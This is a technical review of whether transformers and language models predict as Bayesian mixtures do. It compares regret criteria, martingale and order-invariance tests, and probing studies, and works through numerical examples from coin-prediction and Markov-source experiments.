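The usual rules for predicting a coin of unknown bias are easy to compute, because they need only the counts of ones and zeros. The problem is that the regret criterion accepts any sublinear regret, so a rule's predictions over the first million tosses cannot affect whether it passes, provided that its regret over those tosses is finite. The table gives the probability of a one after each of three histories, under Laplace's rule, KT, the maximum-likelihood plug-in, and the mixture of two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8.

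| Rule | After a single one | After 60 ones in 100 tosses | After 100 ones in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.667 | 0.598 | 0.990 |
| KT | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.995 |
| Maximum-likelihood plug-in | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Two-coin mixture | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

An experimenter who can read the agent's probabilities can tell these four rules apart after one toss. After 60 ones in 100 tosses, the probabilities from Laplace's rule, KT and the plug-in are within 0.002 of one another. A long run of ones separates them again, because Laplace's rule then gives the next toss about twice the probability of being a zero that KT does, and the plug-in gives it no probability of being a zero. If a zero does come next, KT's log loss on that toss is 0.99 bits higher than that of Laplace's rule.

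Even after 60 ones in 100 tosses, the two-coin mixture still predicts differently from the others because its hypothesis class is different. If the coin's bias really is 0.6, this mixture settles on 0.8 and loses an extra 0.151 bits per toss forever, which the regret criterion does detect.

### What the prior is worth in the long run

The regret criterion cannot detect a difference between two priors on the bias that are both smooth and positive everywhere from 0 to 1. Let their densities be $w$ and $v$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the smallest and largest values of the ratio $w(\theta)/v(\theta)$. For any sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ ones,

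$$a\,\xi_v(x_{1:n})\;\le\;\int_0^1 w(\theta)\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta=\xi_w(x_{1:n})\;\le\; b\,\xi_v(x_{1:n}).$$

After taking logarithms, $L_n(\xi_v)-L_n(\xi_w)$ lies between $\log a$ and $\log b$, on every sequence and at every length.

For example, compare the uniform prior with the density $\tfrac12+\theta$, which leans toward ones. The integral is easy here, and the loss of Laplace's rule minus the loss of the tilted mixture is exactly

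$$\log\left(\frac12+\frac{k+1}{n+2}\right).$$

This is always between −1 and 0.585 bits. After 60 ones in 100 tosses it is 0.135 bits, and after 600,000 ones in a million tosses it is 0.138 bits, only 0.003 bits more.

In general, the posterior concentrates around the coin's true bias $\theta$, so only the prior densities near $\theta$ matter, and the difference approaches $\log\big(w(\theta)/v(\theta)\big)$. This formula gives the 0.65 bits that KT eventually loses to Laplace's rule on a fair coin, because the Jeffreys density at one half is $2/\pi$. That density is infinite at 0 and 1, so KT's lead grows without limit on a coin that always lands the same way.

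An agent with sublinear regret against one smooth positive prior therefore has sublinear regret against all of them. Sublinear regret also permits larger differences between predictors. As Feder and Urbanke recall, the mixture over a smooth family with $k$ adjustable parameters has a cumulative regret against the true source of about $\tfrac k2\log n$, plus a constant that depends on the prior near the truth. Suppose each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of eight-valued parts, and each part follows its own Markov chain. Two 8-by-8 transition tables contain 112 free probabilities, while one 64-by-64 table contains 4,032. Each time a long sequence doubles in length, a predictor that learns the large table falls another 1,960 bits behind one that learns the two small tables, yet its regret is still sublinear.

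We therefore learn little from the claim that an agent is "approximately Bayesian with a uniform prior" unless the claim covers the agent's early predictions, includes a figure for its regret, or extends to histories that are improbable under the prior. Chlon and colleagues also found the largest gap between language models and the plug-in predictor in early predictions.

### A reference that knows the family and the prior

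Feder and Urbanke tested claims of this more specific kind on transformers. They generated all the training data, drawing new source parameters from a known prior for each sequence. Their reference, *informed Bayes*, is the exact mixture for the same family and prior. Like the transformer, it must infer the parameters of each sequence. The prior was set when they generated the training data, so nobody could fit it to the transformer's predictions afterwards.

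One family consists of coins whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, or is drawn from a uniform prior. In the others, the next symbol depends on the current one through a table of transition probabilities. To make each row, Feder and Urbanke draw several random probability vectors, multiply them entry by entry and rescale the result. The number of vectors is the *depth*. At depth zero, every symbol is equally likely, and greater depths concentrate the probability on a few symbols.

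The *product* family uses symbols that stand for pairs, as in the example with 112 parameters. In a harder version with 16 symbols, each sequence has its own assignment of labels to pairs, so a predictor must work out which labels belong together. In the *shared-base* family, all 64 rows are reshaped copies of one unknown base distribution, so observing what follows one symbol helps predict what follows another. The *uniform-base* family is a control without that link. The last condition mixes the three 64-symbol families, and the predictor isn't told which one is in use.

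The smallest transformers, used for coins, had two layers and 116,736 parameters. For the other families, the two-layer models had about half a million parameters, the four-layer models 3.4 million, and the eight-layer models 26 million. Every model except the coin models could read at most 1,024 symbols. A limit as $n$ grows therefore does not apply to these transformers, but a gap in bits does.

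We should expect some agreement before seeing any result, because by the chain rule, training a network for low loss on data from the prior is the same as training it to match the mixture. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend this training as a general method of Bayesian prediction and point out that such networks produce the predictions without forming a posterior over hypotheses. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give an explicit construction for one kind of regression. Each attention layer slightly corrects the mean and variance of the prediction, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

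The table gives the largest average gap to informed Bayes, in bits per symbol, that Feder and Urbanke found for each family. Where there are two values, they come from two training runs.

| Source family | Two-layer model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Product, fixed labels | 0.124 | 0.044, 0.049 (four layers) |
| Product, hidden labels | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.025, 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.037, 0.041 (four layers) |
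| Shared base | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.0066, 0.0052 (eight layers) |
| Mixed families, first four symbols | 0.0197, 0.0190 | 0.0080, 0.0067 (four layers) |

The eight-layer models also had more training data, so their improvement is not due to size alone.

For hidden labels, informed Bayes had an excess loss of 0.038 bits after 1,024 symbols, measured against a predictor that knew the source. A Bayesian that ignored the pairs had 0.124. The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than that, at 0.143 and 0.134, while the eight-layer models reached 0.040. Over the whole sequence, the two-layer models lost 108 and 105 bits more than informed Bayes, and the eight-layer models lost 9.6 and 8.5 bits more. Informed Bayes sums over 259,459,200 possible assignments of labels to pairs. No network of this kind could go through them one by one, so the larger transformers must reach nearly the same predictions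 with less computation.

### A test that a plug-in predictor fails

The coin experiments measure how much the choice of prior affects log loss. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the same tosses of coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the cumulative log loss of the transformer with the two-point prior was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors given earlier. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015 bits.

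At least one good predictor that is not Bayesian would fail the test. It knows the two possible biases and always predicts with the likelier one, or with even odds when they tie. After a single 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.8, while the mixture gives 0.68, a divergence of 0.058 bits. The divergence is 0.005 bits when 1s lead 0s by two, and negligible for larger leads. With a coin of bias 0.8, the two counts differ by exactly one about 2.1 times on average over an unlimited run, and by exactly two about 1.8 times. This predictor therefore loses about 0.13 bits more than the mixture in total. It would save 2.16 bits over Laplace's rule, almost nine standard errors from the measured value.

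The transformer and the plug-in differ even more clearly on sequences drawn from the full two-point prior, where the transformer's total gap to the mixture was $0.0017\pm0.0013$ bits and the plug-in's was 0.13. Under the regret criterion, however, the plug-in is approximately Bayesian, since its expected regret never exceeds about 0.13 bits.

As with Laplace's rule, a device that only counts could make the same predictions as the mixture and pass perfectly. If $s$ is the number of ones minus the number of zeros, the mixture's probability for a one is

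$$0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+4^{-s}}.$$

### Four tests beyond the average loss

Feder and Urbanke then kept the trained transformers fixed and tested them in four more unusual situations. In each, the family and the prior determine what informed Bayes should predict.

**Permuted labels.** The test with shuffled labels, in which the transformer and informed Bayes ended with nearly the same large excess loss, also had a prediction attached to it. Write $U$ and $V$ for the two parts of the current symbol as informed Bayes reads it, and $U'$ and $V'$ for the parts of the next one. Informed Bayes can only fit two separate chains, so its excess loss approaches

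$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next value. At depth four, the best pair of separate chains loses 5.345 bits per symbol on a source whose own uncertainty is 3.108 bits. The difference is 2.237 bits. At depth one the predicted limit was 0.966 bits, and after 1,024 symbols informed Bayes had reached 1.039 and the two-layer transformer 1.040.

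A counting rule would approach the same limits by keeping a table of transition counts for each part, adding a constant to every count, and multiplying the two predictions. The match was poor for early predictions, which depend more on the prior. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer was 0.320 bits behind informed Bayes at depth one and 0.209 at depth four. Four-layer models cut these gaps to about 0.09 and 0.06. The agreement was therefore closest late in the sequence, where many other predictors would have agreed too.

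In another test, the source replaced the transition table of one part, or of both, after 256 symbols. Informed Bayes assumes that the source never changes, so observations from before the change distort its predictions for a long time. It predicts the two parts separately, so the KL divergence for a pair is the sum of the divergences for its parts. Changing both tables should therefore add exactly twice as much excess loss as changing one. After 1,024 symbols at depth four, changing one table added 0.173 bits to the transformer's excess loss. The expected increase for changing both was therefore 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits.

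As Feder and Urbanke remark, any predictor that treats the parts separately and symmetrically shows this doubling. The level of the loss is more specific evidence. With both tables changed, the transformer's excess was 0.416 bits and informed Bayes's was 0.417. But a quarter of the symbols at that point date from before the change, and they would slow the recovery of any rule that counts all observations equally. A predictor that gave old symbols less weight would probably have recovered faster and therefore failed the test, despite predicting better.

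**Unseen contexts.** When a symbol appears for the first time, there is no data yet on what follows it. In the shared-base family, informed Bayes can still use what has followed other symbols. At depth one, after 64 symbols, its loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of uniform guessing, and the transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. In the uniform-base family, where other symbols don't help, the transformer guessed almost uniformly, as it should.

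Here Feder and Urbanke did test a competing predictor, a KT rule for 64 symbols that uses only how often each symbol has appeared. It came within about 0.06 bits of informed Bayes at depths zero and one. At depth eight, after 64 symbols, it was $0.211\pm0.049$ bits behind informed Bayes, while the transformer was $0.012\pm0.011$ bits behind. In the uniform-base family, the rule did worse than uniform guessing by up to 0.41 bits. The test therefore excludes a plausible shortcut, predicting from symbol frequencies alone.

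The test on new symbols adds less evidence beyond the average loss than it might seem to. New symbols appeared at the tested point in about a quarter of the sequences. Because divergence is never negative, a model whose expected divergence from the mixture is 0.007 bits over all histories can average at most about 0.03 bits on any quarter of them. A predictor that good on the training family therefore has to do reasonably well on new symbols, whatever its mechanism.

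**Copying.** When a symbol reappears, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. This lowers the loss if the order of the symbols carries information and raises it otherwise. Feder and Urbanke measured the benefit by comparing the loss of a transformer trained on ordered sequences with that of one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn frequencies but not order. At depth three, after 64 symbols, the transformer trained on ordered sequences had a loss $0.263\pm0.028$ bits lower. The corresponding difference between informed Bayes and a Bayesian predictor that used only frequencies was $0.262\pm0.027$ bits.

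At depth zero, the order of the symbols carries no information, and using it made both predictors worse, as expected. After 32 symbols, it added 0.067 and 0.061 bits to the loss in the two transformer runs, about twice the 0.031 bits it added for informed Bayes. A fixed blend of two counts, how often each symbol has followed the current one and how often it has appeared at all, would also lose from using order at depth zero and gain from it at greater depths once it had enough symbols. Nobody tested this rule here, so we don't know whether it would reproduce the gain at depth three.

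### Where the transformers stop matching

The coin models are the easiest place to look for disagreement between a transformer and the Bayesian mixture after improbable histories. Feder and Urbanke gave the model trained on biases 0.2 and 0.8 a coin of bias 0.4. Under either training bias, the chance of 40% ones in 256 tosses is less than one in 400 billion, so the model had almost certainly not seen such a sequence among its 1.28 million training sequences. The posterior of informed Bayes, the mixture over the two training biases, converges on 0.2, which gives an excess loss of 0.151 bits per toss. The transformer's predictions differed from the mixture's and were better, with an excess loss of 0.130 bits per toss.

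They also switched the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through. When the switch came after 128 tosses, the excess losses of the transformer and informed Bayes differed by as much as 0.174 bits on a single prediction. The transformer trained on uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference in all these tests. Under its uniform prior, every count of ones in 256 tosses has probability 1/257, so its training data included many histories with similar counts.

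Kang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training range in regression. Their transformers needed normalized attention weights to remain reliable on more examples than they had trained on. On a set of house prices, a pretrained network followed the exact Bayesian prediction closely except in areas with no sales nearby.

These departures, like the earlier predictor that changes its behaviour after 100 ones in a row, limit what we can infer from the successes. Feder and Urbanke warn that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation". Their evidence rules out particular alternatives, such as the rule based on symbol frequencies, and supports the per-step criterion on typical histories from the training prior. A Bayesian mechanism would explain the results, but so would a good approximation to the Bayesian function that becomes inaccurate where training data were scarce.

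### Scoring closeness and accuracy separately

Training on samples from a prior may make accuracy and closeness to Bayes rise together, so a case in which they need not is more informative. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) scored the two separately in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* A *Bayesian neural network* has a prior over its weights and averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. To approximate this average closely, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weight settings by simulating the motion of a particle. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

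They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation. *Agreement* is the percentage of test images on which a method and HMC name the same class, and total variation is averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one HMC run with the other two, which shows how much of the remaining distance may be sampling error.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | TV from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | TV, corrupted images |
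|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Average of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical sampling | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
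| Cyclical sampling, rescaled steps | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 0.205 |

On clean images, accuracy and closeness to HMC mostly rise together. However, Langevin sampling was almost as accurate as HMC but predicted a different class from HMC on more than 8% of the images. Cyclical sampling with rescaled steps was one percentage point less accurate than the average of 50 networks but slightly closer to HMC. The average of 50 networks uses no explicit posterior, yet it was closer to HMC than the method with independent Gaussian weights, which is designed to approximate the posterior. A method's Bayesian derivation therefore does not reliably indicate whether it meets a per-step criterion.

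On blurred or otherwise corrupted images, accuracy has little to do with closeness to the Bayesian average. HMC was the least accurate method at 70.9%, level with a single ordinary network, and a predictor that matched it perfectly would have scored the same. Langevin sampling scored eight points higher, although its predictions were at a total variation distance of 0.214 from HMC's. The training data contain no corrupted images, so the Bayesian average is not guaranteed to do well on them.

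This comparison is a limited test of the per-step criterion. Accuracy counts only wrong guesses, not the probabilities. HMC is an approximation, and Izmailov and colleagues found that its runs did not fully explore the space of weights, although they saw no sign of problems in the predictions. But they fixed the prior, the reference and the distance before scoring the methods that need less computation, and the scores show that classifying well is different from being close to the Bayesian average.

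Others used the same measures. A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, scored entries on image classification by agreement and total variation. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports that the winner reached 78.7% agreement and a total variation of 0.198 on CIFAR-10. The runner-up was further from HMC on CIFAR-10, at 77.8% and 0.219, but slightly closer than the winner on a set of medical images. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used the published HMC samples to score groups of randomized networks, and found that one such group matched HMC's spread of confidence better than ordinary ensembles did. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), combining several approximations, each centred on a different solution, gave predictions closer to HMC's than a single such approximation or an ensemble of ordinary networks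 did.

### When departing from the training prior helps

The HMC reference was not built for corrupted images. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder mismatch, in which the training tasks are a sample from the population of tasks that matters. A task is a list of eight weights. Each example gives eight random inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each output from the examples before it.

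The training tasks came from a fixed list of $M$ tasks, which the experimenters had drawn from a Gaussian distribution. This gives two Bayesian reference predictors. The first is a mixture over the list, which weights each task by how well it fits the examples so far and has the lowest possible expected training loss. The second uses the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. It makes the same predictions as *ridge regression*, which fits the weights by least squares while shrinking them toward zero, and it is the best predictor for new tasks from the same distribution.

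With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer performed like the mixture over the list, well on listed tasks and badly on new ones. As the list grew, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. For moderately long lists, below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought it back to the mixture. Above the threshold, more training on the same list brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the mixture minimizes the training loss, and it predicted new tasks about as well as possible.

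Four times as much training did not move the threshold in a smaller model, where it was lower, so the transformer was probably not just on its way to the mixture over the list. It was not using a blurred version of the list either. Raventós and colleagues spread each listed task into a small Gaussian cloud, with the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat the resulting mixture.

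The title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is right relative to the prior that the training data define. Under squared error, the departure raises the transformer's training loss above the minimum by its average squared distance from the mixture over the list. Relative to the Gaussian prior, the transformer is approximately Bayesian by a per-step criterion. The experimenters specified both references beforehand, so they could show that one description failed while the other held.

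Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every training sequence, so their transformers had no list to memorize and the two priors were the same. They expect the match with Bayes to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. Nobody can yet write down the corresponding reference predictors for language models trained on human text. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear even how to divide such text into tasks or count them.

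## Do coherence tests and internal evidence show that a predictor is Bayesian?

Researchers have no reference mixture for language models, so they have looked for signs of Bayesian prediction that they can test without specifying a prior. Some check whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other in the way an exact Bayesian's would be. Others look inside the network for something like a posterior.

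### Two tests that need no prior

Suppose someone tosses a coin of fixed but unknown bias. By de Finetti's theorem, reordering the past tosses changes none of an exact Bayesian's predictions, whatever its prior over the bias. The Bayesian also expects, on average, to make the same prediction later as it makes now. This is the *martingale property*, another way of stating that the tosses are conditionally identically distributed:

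$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[p_{t+k}(a)\mid x_{<t}\big]=p_t(a).$$

The expectation is over continuations that the predictor generates from its own probabilities. The property holds for the Bayesian because the bias never changes, so on present evidence the next toss and the hundredth from now are equally likely to be a one. For example, after two ones and a zero, Laplace's rule gives probability 3/5 that the next toss is a one. A one would raise this probability to 4/6 and a zero would lower it to 3/6, so its expected value after the next toss is $0.6\times\tfrac46+0.4\times\tfrac36=\tfrac35$.

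An experimenter can run both tests without knowing the prior or the source. To test order invariance, they shuffle the observations and compare the predictions. To test the martingale property, they extend the sequence many times by sampling from the predictor's own predictions, and check whether its average prediction drifts.

Neither test compares predictions with outcomes, so a predictor can pass both and still predict badly. For example, a predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 to a one passes both, because it is an exact Bayesian with all its prior weight on the fair coin. If Laplace's mixture generates the tosses, the predictor's regret grows by about 0.28 bits per toss in the long run.

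The maximum-likelihood plug-in passes too, although it is the usual example of a predictor that isn't Bayesian. After $k$ ones in $n$ tosses it gives a one probability $k/n$, and the average of its two possible next predictions is

$$\frac kn\cdot\frac{k+1}{n+1}+\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac kn.$$

After a one on the first flip, the plug-in predictor makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who believes the coin always lands the same way. The plug-in predictor's expected regret is infinite.

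The table compares six rules for predicting a coin. For the last column, Laplace's mixture generates the tosses and is also the comparator.

| Rule | Reordering changes nothing | No expected drift | Sublinear expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum-likelihood plug-in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability 2/3 for the side that is ahead | Yes | No | No |
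| Moving a tenth of the way toward each new toss | No | Yes | No |
| Markov version of Laplace's rule | No | No | Yes |

The Markov version has low regret even though it drifts. After a single 1, its probability of a 1 is 1/2 on the next toss and, on average, 7/12 on the toss after that.

Other methods can also fail the martingale test without serious consequences. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, study predictors that, at each step, give slightly different forecasts for the next observation and the one after it. If these differences have a finite expected sum, the predictions converge, and observations late in the sequence are almost exchangeable. Kernel estimators, which spread probability around the values already seen, fail the martingale test but can meet this weaker condition.

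### What a violation costs in log loss

Drift does put a lower limit on regret. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a predictor's present probability of a one and its average probability of a one $m$ steps into its own simulations. Choose any mixture over coins, and let $R$ be the predictor's expected regret, in nats, over the next $m$ tosses if that mixture generates them. By the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, the predictor and the mixture differ by at most $\sqrt{R/2}$ in the probability of any event among those tosses. That covers both a one on the next toss and a one on the $m$-th. The mixture gives those two events equal probability, so

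$$\delta\le2\sqrt{R/2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad R\ge\frac{\delta^2}2.$$

A drift of 0.1 therefore implies a total regret of at least 0.005 nats, or 0.0072 bits, over the $m$ tosses. The limit applies to every prior over biases, so a clear drift shows that the predictor doesn't exactly match any mixture over coins, though the minimum regret it implies can be tiny.

### Martingale tests of language models

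Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without further training, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the martingale test on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the drift with the range that sampling error would produce in an exact Bayesian predictor.

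Most models stayed within the range over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more left it over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used sentences describing whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

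Falck and colleagues also measured how much the models' simulated futures varied, which indicates how uncertain the models were about the bias. This uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as the prompt includes more tosses, but it shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They also explained why long simulations are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step simulations and 63% of 100-step ones.

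*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found less drift in a more ordinary setting. Two language models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in context. Their answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with independently sampled answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

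Less drift did not always mean better predictions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 had an average log loss of 5.49 when it answered directly. Averaging its repeated answers, starting from one sampled answer, lowered this to 1.05. After the fine-tuning, which reduced drift further, the log loss was 2.21, but this was for the model's first prediction rather than an average over many answers, so it is not strictly comparable with the 1.05. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not ensure good calibration.

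In other settings, violations do accompany worse predictions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a language model's initial belief predicts the direction its belief moves during reasoning. Models tended to move further toward whatever they already favoured, and their forecasts were less accurate where this tendency was stronger. But a model whose belief never changed would also get a perfect score of zero.

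### The cost of using one order

Chlon and colleagues replied to the martingale criticism in 2025 and revised their reply in June 2026. They accept that language models violate the exact properties, which they call *structural Bayesianity*, but argue that regret is the right measure for a predictor. They then calculate how much regret results from order sensitivity.

Suppose the order of the examples in a prompt is irrelevant. The mixture's prediction $\xi$ is then the same for every order $g$, but the model's prediction $p^g$ may vary. Let $\bar p$ be the average of $p^g$ over orders. The model's expected divergence from the mixture, for a random order, is

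$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D(\xi\,\|\,p^g)\big]=\sum_a\xi(a)\Big(\log\xi(a)-\mathbb{E}_g\big[\log p^g(a)\big]\Big).$$

Adding and subtracting $\log\bar p(a)$ inside the bracket gives

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D(\xi\,\|\,p^g)\big]=D(\xi\,\|\,\bar p)+\sum_a\xi(a)\Big(\log\bar p(a)-\mathbb{E}_g\big[\log p^g(a)\big]\Big).$$

The last sum is the extra log loss from using a single order instead of the order-averaged predictor. It is never negative, because the logarithm is concave. When the mixture generates the data, the model's expected regret, summed over steps, equals the regret of the order-averaged predictor plus the total extra loss from using one order.

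For example, after two ones and a zero, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.6 that the next toss is a one. Suppose a model that overweights recent tosses gives 0.5 after 110, 0.65 after 101 and 0.8 after 011. Its average divergence from Laplace's rule is 0.063 bits. The mean of its three predictions, 0.65, diverges by only 0.008 bits, so using one order instead of averaging over all three adds an average of 0.055 bits.

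Chlon and colleagues also prove that if predictions under two random orders differ by $\delta$ in root-mean-square total variation, the average divergence from the mixture is at least $\delta^2/2$ nats. This is the same lower bound as for drift, so a difference of 0.1 again guarantees only 0.0072 bits of regret.

### How close were the models?

Chlon and colleagues gave 256 binary examples to two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, and compared each model's next prediction with the KT rule's. The KL divergence was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

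Chlon and colleagues computed these divergences after mixing a 1% share of the uniform distribution into the models' raw probabilities, which puts a floor of 0.5% under each binary outcome. The mixing can raise a divergence by at most 0.0145 bits, about the size of the reported figures, but it can lower one by much more. For example, after 256 ones in a row, KT still assigns a probability of 0.0019 to a zero. If a model assigned it one in a billion, the raw divergence would be 0.038 bits, but the mixing would reduce it to 0.002. The reported figures can therefore hide overconfidence about rare outcomes, and Chlon and colleagues say the figures are not evidence about the raw probabilities.

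With the same floor, the maximum-likelihood plug-in is within 0.002 bits of KT after 256 tosses, whatever the counts. It would therefore have scored better than either language model, so the figures at 256 examples also do not favour a Bayesian description over a plug-in.

Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with the plug-in on fewer examples. The table gives the KL divergence, in bits, of each model from KT and from the plug-in.

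| Data and model | 4 examples: from KT | 4 examples: from plug-in | 256 examples: from KT | 256 examples: from plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, 7B | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Two symbols, 14B | 0.019 | 0.166 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols, 7B | 0.116 | 0.878 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Four symbols, 14B | 0.132 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The models are much closer to KT than to the plug-in with four examples, but almost equally far from both with 256. All these figures use order-averaged predictions, which removes the extra loss from using a single order, and the model is the first argument of the KL divergence, so they are not comparable with the 0.020 and 0.011 bits above.

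Here too, the size of the gap depends on the floor, because without it the plug-in would be infinitely far from the model in many prompts. After four ones, a prediction that assigns probability 0.1 to a zero is 0.30 bits from the plug-in with a 1% floor and 0.63 bits with a 0.1% floor. A lower floor would widen the gap, so the floor does not cause the models to look closer to KT than to the plug-in at four examples.

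The comparison rules out a predictor that treats unseen symbols as impossible. It gives little evidence about which prior fits best, because the differences between KT and Laplace's rule were much smaller and varied in sign.

Chlon and colleagues then examined the source of order sensitivity. A transformer normally receives a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks each symbol's position in the sequence. The researchers trained small transformers on coin tosses, each with one of four kinds of encoding or none. Without an encoding, reordering the tosses changed the predictions only by rounding error. But regret against KT, averaged over orderings, was about the same across all five designs, between 0.0017 and 0.0022 bits per toss. Even an untrained network would pass the order test without an encoding, because that design guarantees order invariance whatever the network has learned.

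Making a trained model less sensitive to the order of examples can worsen its predictions. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count at each example in Qwen2.5, the variance between orders fell by a factor of 21, but average log loss rose by about 3%.

However, the extra log loss from using a single order is not always small. In question answering from 3 to 60 pieces of evidence, it was 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 and 0.014 for Llama 3.1. If extra loss of that size persisted as the data grew, regret would grow linearly.

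The two groups' results are compatible. A divergence of 0.011 bits per step adds up to 1.1 bits of regret over 100 steps, at which point the bound above allows any amount of drift. Falck and colleagues show that the models they tested were not exactly Bayesian on the data they used, but not whether those models' regret was large. Chlon and colleagues show that incoherence does not imply poor prediction. Their evidence comes from simple data and at most 256 examples, so we cannot tell from it whether regret is sublinear.

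### Beliefs in simulated continuations

When a predictor has the martingale property, its simulations reveal more than its next prediction does. If an exact Bayesian extends a sequence of coin tosses by simulation, the frequency of ones converges to a limit. Over many simulations from the same starting sequence, the distribution of these limits is the posterior over the coin's bias.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*) trained small transformers on samples from known priors and applied this method to them. When the prompt contained no tosses, the distribution of the coin model's simulated frequencies closely matched the uniform prior used in training. When the prompt contained 32 tosses with 5 ones, the distribution closely matched the exact posterior.

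Simulating future observations from a predictor's own probabilities can separate predictors that agree on the next observation. A Bayesian who is certain that a coin is fair and one with a uniform prior over its bias both give the first toss even odds. In long simulations, the final frequency of heads is always near 1/2 for the first Bayesian and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the second. Their predictions already differ after one toss, and the simulations only collect these predictions over many possible futures.

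Aswadi and colleagues also trained transformers on short and long lists of tasks, following the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues. In one family of tasks, with twelve symbols drawn at random from an urn, the simulated posteriors moved from the listed tasks toward the full prior as the list grew. Comparing next-symbol predictions at the same prompt length did not reveal this change.

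For regression prompts from tasks outside a list of eight, the simulated posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the transformer's predictions reflected some other posterior or the method had failed. The method assumes that the transformer's simulated observations eventually become exchangeable, and the researchers had no practical way to check this.

### Information that a network holds and information that it uses

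Another approach is to look for the posterior inside the network. Researchers usually do this by fitting a *probe*, a simple function that estimates some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) trained small transformers on tasks with known posteriors. In one task, the network had to learn a new one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs from the pairs revealed so far. Its average KL divergence from the exact prediction was 0.0008 nats for inputs it had not seen before, and its activations varied along a path that tracked the remaining uncertainty. A rule that crosses out used outputs would also make the exact predictions.

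For hidden Markov data, Agarwal and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation of 0.018. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation to 0.0074 at that divergence, so the two figures can't both be averages over the same predictions.

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six language models that had never trained on hidden Markov sources. They put 20,000 symbols from one such source in the prompt and fitted linear probes to the activations. Across 40 sources, the best layer's probe explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the exact belief state. Probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs recovered almost nothing.

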